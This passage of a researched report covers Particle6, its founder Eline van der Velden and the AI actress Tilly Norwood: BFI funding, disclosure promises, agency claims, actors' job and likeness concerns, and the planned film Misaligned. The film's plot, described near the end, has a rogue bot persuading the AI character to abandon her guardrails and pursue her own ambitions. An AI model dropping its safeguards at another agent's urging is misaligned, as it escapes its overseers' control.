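Even if total spending didn't fall, the money might go to different people. Van der Velden told The Drop that one person would soon be able to make a £50 million film in a bedroom, which could mean less work for film crews. For actors, she suggests licensing digital copies of themselves that could appear in several productions at once. That would suit actors who are already in demand, but a producer who can license a star's copy cheaply has less reason to hire an unknown actor.

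Her own company has been hiring. In March 2026 Sarina Da Costa Gomez, a brand designer who had spent more than seven years at the advertising group WPP, became its first executive creative director and began recruiting designers, editors and directors. In December Van der Velden said the team had grown six-fold in just over a year (Creamer, 2026, *Tilly Norwood studio adds Head of Character, Scripted Producer*). The new head of character, Jeremiah Krage, once played Tinky Winky in *Teletubbies*, and the new scripted producer, Laura Hafes, had worked on *The Crown*. Heather Mills, a video editor who had worked with Van der Velden on and off for a decade, became a "senior AI filmmaker". Her promotion is a good example of the retraining that Van der Velden recommends. But a fast-growing studio would be hiring whether or not AI was reducing work elsewhere.

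In October 2025, the argument turned from jobs to public money when the actor and podcaster Alexa Morden found that Particle6 had received a grant from the British Film Institute (BFI), which distributes government funding for film. Morden objected to public money supporting technology that "literally replaces creatives", mxdwn reported. No Film School's *Tilly Norwood's Creator Denies BFI Funding Was Used* puts the grant at around $161,000 (about £120,000).

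Van der Velden denied that any of it had paid for Tilly Norwood. She said that the 2023 grant had gone on attending markets and conferences, acquiring rights and hiring a head of international outreach, and that she had funded the character herself through a separate company, Xicoia. The BFI's award notice supports the main part of her account, listing the grant's purpose as hiring a head of international business development and paying for marketing. The BFI also told Morden that the grant and the character shared no activity or resources.

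Her denial is probably true, but the timing doesn't prove it. The BFI spreads these grants over three years, and Xicoia began in February 2025, well within that period. Xicoia has a service agreement with Particle6, so the two businesses were not entirely separate. A grant that covers one salary can free up money for something else, but there is no evidence that this happened.

### Disclosure and the company's own tools

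In April 2025, Van der Velden said that in scripted programmes "the audience should never know AI was involved", because that was how people would accept it. Particle6 now promises the opposite on its home page: "If AI made it, shaped it or materially changed it, we say so."

She may have meant that AI should look good enough for nobody to notice, since she added that the result had to "feel human". A labelled programme can meet that standard, but viewers who read the label will know that AI was used, so the two statements conflict as worded. The change could be explained by Hearst's earlier promise to tell viewers of *Straten van Toen* when they were watching AI-generated material, or by the row over Tilly Norwood, which had made it unwise for the company to favour secrecy.

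The new promise is also very broad. Under the 2026 wording, the company would have to tell the audience that AI shaped the casting and music of *Two Sides of History*. Van der Velden and Parulski described this use of AI in detail, but in a trade magazine that few viewers read.

The company has also contradicted itself about its technology. In April 2025 The Drop reported that Particle6 was building proprietary tools, including the format creator, and on its home page the company still advertises "our AI DeepFame engine" for making avatars. But in its FAQ it writes, "We don't create proprietary tools", and explains that its staff combine other companies' products. The FAQ is easier to believe, because training a video model from scratch would be far beyond a company of this size. The format creator could work similarly to the custom GPTs that Particle6 has also advertised, which are versions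 of ChatGPT that a customer sets up with its own instructions and documents.

Particle6 relies on other companies' models, which limits what it can promise about copyright. The company says in its FAQ that its projects use no existing intellectual property without consent and payment, but this promise can only cover what its own staff put into the tools. Van der Velden told de Jong that she hopes the AI companies have paid properly for their training data, but said they are not always open about it.

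## Tilly Norwood, Xicoia and the planned film Misaligned (2025 to 2026)

Tilly Norwood is a fictional 24-year-old British actress whose pictures, voice and videos Particle6 makes with AI. The character first appeared on Instagram in July 2025. Van der Velden told Priestley that the British reaction was "relaxed" at first, and that people "lost their minds" two months later, when she took the character to Zurich and Hollywood noticed.

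### Making the character

Van der Velden modelled Tilly's career on AI influencers, fictional people who post on social media as if they were real. One of the best known, Lil Miquela, had appeared in a Prada campaign and, in 2020, signed with CAA, one of the largest Hollywood talent agencies. In The Ankler's *A Fascinating, Unsettling Conversation with Tilly Norwood’s Creator*, a stage interview from a Lisbon technology conference in November 2025, Van der Velden said that ChatGPT's release had led her to expect a market for such characters. She wanted Britain to export them.

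She has since given other reasons. In March 2026 she told the trade site TheWrap that she had wanted to play many different characters through Tilly without becoming famous herself, and found it ironic that she then had to give so many interviews. In July she said that "Tilly was made to be a talking point," according to *Creator defends AI ‘actor’ Tilly Norwood after feature film backlash* (2026), a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg. By September she was describing the character as an alternative to "writing a boring white paper" about AI, in The A.V. Club's *AI bot Tilly Norwood would love to work with Tom Holland*. She may have had all of these motives, but only the commercial one is well documented from before the backlash.

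The team wanted a woman who looked British and, above all, real. They used publicly available image generators and went through about 2,000 pictures before Van der Velden saw one and thought, "that's her!" Generating the same woman again was hard because the same description can produce a different face each time, and the tools of early 2025 were less consistent than later ones. The team then spent months on her backstory, personality and name. The Ankler's interviewer said 15 people were involved.

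The name had to sound British and be unique. Van der Velden said in Lisbon that there was no other Tilly Norwood in the world, and that the actor Ryan Reynolds had proved it by looking for one. But Reynolds had made an advertisement for the phone company Mint Mobile with a customer called Natalie Norwood, whose nickname is Tilly.

Van der Velden also says that copyright protects Tilly's images, videos and voice because of the human effort behind them. Copyright generally protects creative choices, not effort alone, so a better argument would be that her team chose the face and then built a character around it.

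### AI Commissioner

Tilly's first role was in *AI Commissioner*, a comedy sketch about the future of television development, which Particle6 released on 30 July 2025. The sketch had sixteen characters and took a month to make. The team used ten AI tools, and ChatGPT generated the script.

The reviews were bad. Stuart Heritage of The Guardian found the sketch technically competent but "relentlessly unfunny to watch", and noticed that Tilly's teeth kept blurring into a single white block. Joshua Wolens of PC Gamer thought her mouth moved as if her skeleton were about to leave her body. William Hughes of The A.V. Club complained of the uncanny valley, the unease people feel at a figure that looks almost human. Heritage wrote on 30 September, two months after the release and at the height of the row over the character, so he was hardly watching without preconceptions. But Van der Velden later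 acknowledged to TheWrap that the early videos were rough.

The pictures have presumably improved since then, because the tools have. The script is harder to excuse, because comedy was the one part of the job in which Van der Velden had long experience and an award. It's odd that she let a chatbot write the sketch that introduced Tilly Norwood, unless she wanted to show that a chatbot could.

### Xicoia and DeepFame

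Van der Velden set up Xicoia to create AI characters and earn money from them. She announced it in September 2025 as "the world's first AI talent studio", a separate business from Particle6. Broadcast reported that it planned about 40 characters for films, podcasts, TikTok, brand campaigns and video games. Xicoia was also working with unnamed Hollywood stars who wanted to appear as their younger selves, and with the estates of dead performers.

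The characters were supposed to run on DeepFame, which Xicoia called a "personality engine". Deadline reported at the launch that they would hold unscripted conversations, perform monologues, respond to trends in real time and change their tone to suit each platform, with people overseeing them. Xicoia planned to license DeepFame to other companies later. A system like this normally gives a language model a written description of the character and a record of earlier conversations, then passes its replies to a voice generator and an animated face. Xicoia has not said whether DeepFame works this way.

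DeepFame was probably more of a plan than a product at the time. Two months after the announcement, Van der Velden said her team had finished Tilly's looks and was now working on her personality. In 2026 she told Priestley that they were still building a "prompt terminal for her brain", which would let other people interact with the character. She likened this to raising a child from newborn to 18 in a couple of months.

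Xicoia plans to own a fictional world, the "Tillyverse", and earn money from its characters, a business model closer to Marvel's than to an actor's. To develop the Tillyverse, the company hired Mark Whelan from Amazon Prime Video. Gizmodo reported that he had run social media strategy there for shows such as *Clarkson's Farm*. Van der Velden has said she hopes somebody might eventually want to buy Tilly.

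### Zurich and the talent agencies

On 27 September 2025 Van der Velden spoke at the Zurich Summit, the industry strand of the Zurich Film Festival. According to *AI Actress Tilly Norwood Debuts at Zurich Summit* (Barraclough, 2025), published in Variety, she said studios had told her in February that AI would come to nothing, but by May they wanted to work with her. She said people had also been puzzled by Tilly at first, but "now we're going to be announcing which agency is going to be representing her", which she expected to do within a few months.

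Diana Lodderhose of Deadline interviewed Van der Velden on stage, and Deadline reported her claim that agents were interested in Tilly Norwood under the headline "Talent Agents Circle AI Actress Tilly Norwood". Other outlets repeated the claim. *Hollywood erupts as talent agents circle ‘AI actor’ Tilly Norwood* (Smith, 2025), a Fortune article, attributed it to Deadline. Vulture later criticised Deadline for printing the claim as fact without checking it.

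Actors reacted within a day or two. Melissa Barrera, of the *Scream* films, hoped that clients of any agent who signed Tilly would leave that agent, and Natasha Lyonne and Kiersey Clemons also suggested a boycott. Emily Blunt called the character "really, really scary". The British and Canadian actors' unions joined SAG-AFTRA in condemning it. Van der Velden received death threats, which she called a low point.

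Gersh and WME publicly refused to represent Tilly Norwood. WME's co-chairman Richard Weitz told TheWrap, "We represent humans." Their refusals don't show whether either agency had talked to Van der Velden. In Lisbon she said discussions with agencies were continuing, but would not say whether they involved CAA, WME or UTA, the three biggest. She added that she hadn't expected a fuss because Lil Miquela had already had an agent.

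No agency appears to have signed Tilly. The announcement promised in Zurich never came, and a year later *Aktorka wygenerowana przez AI chce zagrać z Tomem Hollandem* (Piwoński, 2026), a report on a Polish games site, still described her as having no agent. Given the precedent, Van der Velden probably talked to some agents, but no agency has confirmed this, and she was at the very least premature to talk about an announcement.

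### Jobs

SAG-AFTRA's statement, quoted in The Nightly's *‘Actor’ Tilly Norwood is at the centre of Hollywood*, said the character "creates the problem of using stolen performances to put actors out of work". That makes two accusations, one about where the technology came from and one about what producers will do with it.

Van der Velden replied to criticism about jobs in an Instagram post, which World of Reel reprinted. She wrote that Tilly was "not a replacement for a human being, but a creative work", called AI "a new paintbrush" and compared it to animation, puppetry and CGI. By November she was predicting that an "AI genre" would exist alongside film, television and animation, and that Tilly would stay in it. She has since argued that the character creates work, according to CBS News' *Tilly Norwood's creator insists the AI actor is creating Hollywood jobs*.

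The comparison with animation is only partly fair. Cartoons did not put actors out of work, and animated films employ them for the voices. But an AI film with generated voices may employ no performers, and it competes with live-action films for the same audiences and money. Van der Velden can keep Tilly out of live-action films, but she can't stop another producer from using the same tools to fill a small part. She seems to accept this. In Lisbon she said that if she were in charge of the guidelines, AI actors would not be allowed to take real actors' jobs, and she wanted the creative industries to write those guidelines before technology companies did.

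Her earlier publicity also makes the reply less convincing. In September 2025 she promoted Xicoia with "stars that never tire, never age", and wrote on LinkedIn that audiences don't care "whether the star has a pulse". Those are reasons for a producer to prefer an AI performer to a human one, so actors had some grounds for reading them that way.

In its 2026 contract talks, SAG-AFTRA proposed that studios pay a fee whenever they used an AI actor. ArcaMax reported that the proposal became known as the "Tilly tax". The idea was that a studio would have no financial reason to replace a person if the fee was as large as the saving.

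### Training data and likeness

The accusation of theft is about the data used to train the models behind Tilly. SAG-AFTRA objects that this data may include the work of performers who did not consent to its use and were not paid for it.

Van der Velden largely concedes the point. In the Reuters interview she admitted that she knew little about the training data of the tools she used, and said, "we just have to accept that it's been trained on all of us". She had already said in Lisbon that AI companies should license and pay for what they use. Her company's copyright rules can't change what data a finished model was trained on.

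Some friendly coverage has made stronger claims for Van der Velden than she makes herself. The Ankler's interviewer wrote that she "works only with licensed material", and Priestley wrote that Tilly had not been trained on any proprietary data. Neither claim is compatible with a model that was trained on "all of us" and whose owner won't say exactly how, though Priestley may have meant only that Particle6 did not train its own model.

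The Scottish actress Briony Monroe alleged that Particle6 had modelled Tilly on her face and mannerisms. She consulted the British actors' union Equity, but the outcome is not public. The musician Stella Hennen also posted a side-by-side comparison and called Tilly her doppelgänger.

Van der Velden says that the character is original, that she didn't want to infringe on anyone's likeness, and that her team avoids copyrighted references in its prompts. If so, nobody set out to copy Monroe. But her team searched some 2,000 faces for one that could pass for a real young British actress, and such a face will almost certainly resemble some real ones. Two women recognising themselves in the same picture is what you would expect from chance. A model can also closely reproduce a face from its training data without being asked to. Van der Velden can't see that data, so she can't rule this out.

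### A woman who can't refuse

Several critics objected to the choice of a young woman. One, quoted in the headline of Smith's article, was not surprised that the first major AI actor was "a young woman they can fully control". In November 2025 the actress Jameela Jamil called the idea "deeply disturbing", because Tilly looked like a teenager and could not refuse a type of sex scene.

Particle6 had already joked about this in a video on Tilly's Instagram account, in which an AI-generated executive in a development meeting says he loves her because she'll do anything he says. When The Ankler's interviewer brought up the video, Van der Velden answered that she had a background in comedy and satire. The joke fits her experience of auditions in Los Angeles, where people kept telling her how to look, but she was now selling the product that the executive liked so much.

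Her serious answer was that Tilly would have "guardrails, morals and values", and that the owner of any character would want to decide whether it did nudity. That leaves the decision to the owner, who will be somebody else if she sells Tilly. Real actresses, unlike a fictional character, have something to lose, because they would find it harder to turn down a scene if the producer could use an AI character instead. Van der Velden has hinted, however, that an AI actor might sometimes be the more ethical choice. She gave no example, but her interviewer suggested child actors.

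### Take the Lead

In December 2025 Van der Velden promised that Tilly would not take roles from real actors. The character returned in March 2026 in a music video, *Take the Lead*, with a song written as a response to the critics. The lyrics include "I'm just a tool, but I've got life", and the video includes a note crediting 18 real humans, among them costume designers, editors and an actor.

Van der Velden was the actor who performed the movements and expressions, and software put Tilly's appearance over hers. The singing came from Suno, an AI music generator, as Van der Velden calls herself a terrible singer. Until then her team had mostly typed instructions and hoped for a usable performance. "You might get lucky," she told Priestley, but you might not. She now uses both methods.

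SAG-AFTRA had complained that Tilly had no life experience or emotion to draw on, but a captured performance draws on the performer's own. Charles Pulliam-Moore of The Verge had called Tilly essentially a digital puppet, which is close to literally true with performance capture. Van der Velden is also acting again, playing a young woman who doesn't exist, much as she did in *Miss Holland*.

She told TheWrap that actors could do the same with "digital twins", AI copies of themselves, and perform in pyjamas while software added the make-up and a setting such as a castle. But in a survey by TheWrap and the research firm NRG, 56% of people thought AI actors would never give a human-quality performance.

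### Misaligned

Van der Velden also said in March that Hollywood directors were working with Tilly on several projects, and that something would appear within a few months. A spokeswoman described this as experimentation. The directors have not been named. In early July, Tilly was announced as the star of a feature film called *Misaligned*. Drop Media's *Particle 6 begins development on AI feature film Misaligned* reported that Particle6 had first tested the character in scripted scenes made for internal use.

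IBM's *AI actor Tilly Norwood is getting a feature film* (2026) notes that the title *Misaligned* refers to AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The film is a comedy-drama set in the Tillyverse, a digital world in the Cloud. Tilly has no body or childhood but has access to everyone else's experience. A seductive rogue bot from the dark web persuades her to abandon her guardrails and develop desires and ambitions, and she becomes more famous as she becomes more human. According to Televisual, she also grows ashamed of having been built on the whole of humanity. Van der Velden has written SAG-AFTRA's complaint about training data into the plot.

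IBC calls *Misaligned* both an AI feature film and a "hybrid production with traditional film and TV professionals". "Hybrid" here seems to describe the crew, since Particle6 has not said that the film will include real footage. The company has a team of more than 30. It has not set a release date, though Van der Velden told Reuters in July that she hoped to finish within 12 months. Its tools could then generate at most 30 seconds of video at a time, so a 90-minute film would need at least 180 clips. Few shots in an ordinary film last that long, so the limit is a smaller obstacle than keeping the characters and sets consistent, or making people want to watch a full-length film after a short sketch got such poor reviews.

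### Interviews and refused roles

While promoting the film, Particle6 let the broadcaster Piers Morgan interview an interactive version of Tilly, which began speaking Cantonese partway through. The company planned another appearance at the IBC trade fair in September, according to Webb's *IBC keynote Eline van der Velden on creating AI actor Tilly Norwood*. Later that month Van der Velden took the character back to Zurich, where it answered the audience's questions on screen. Asked which actors it would like to work with, the software named Tom Holland and Olivia Colman, but only as digital twins in an AI production. That condition is also company policy, so the answer reflects the software's guardrails more than any preference.

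At the same event, Van der Velden joked that she had programmed Tilly to become the most famous AI actress and had no idea how she had managed it. Tilly became famous mainly because people argued about her. Van der Velden told Webb more directly, "I'm in control of what Tilly does."

She also told Deadline that September that Tilly had received a huge number of offers over the past year, and that she had refused every role in a traditional film. In Nieuws.nl's *AI-actrice Tilly Norwood krijgt 'veel aanbiedingen'* (2026), she explains that Tilly was not made for such roles. She had said much the same in Lisbon, where she mentioned turning down a feature film with real actors. She has not named the films or the producers, so she is the only source for the offers, as she is for the agents' interest.

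In July 2025 Van der Velden said she wanted Tilly to be "the next Scarlett Johansson or Natalie Portman", both of whom made their names in traditional films. Johansson was also an awkward choice because in 2024 she had objected to a ChatGPT voice that she thought sounded like hers. When The Ankler's interviewer brought up the comparison in November 2025, Van der Velden added "of the AI genre". She may have meant that all along, but there is no sign of the qualification before the backlash. The goal is also much easier to reach with it, since the genre barely exists and Tilly is already its best-known performer. Tilly still had no released feature film when Van der Velden took the character back to Zurich in September 2026.
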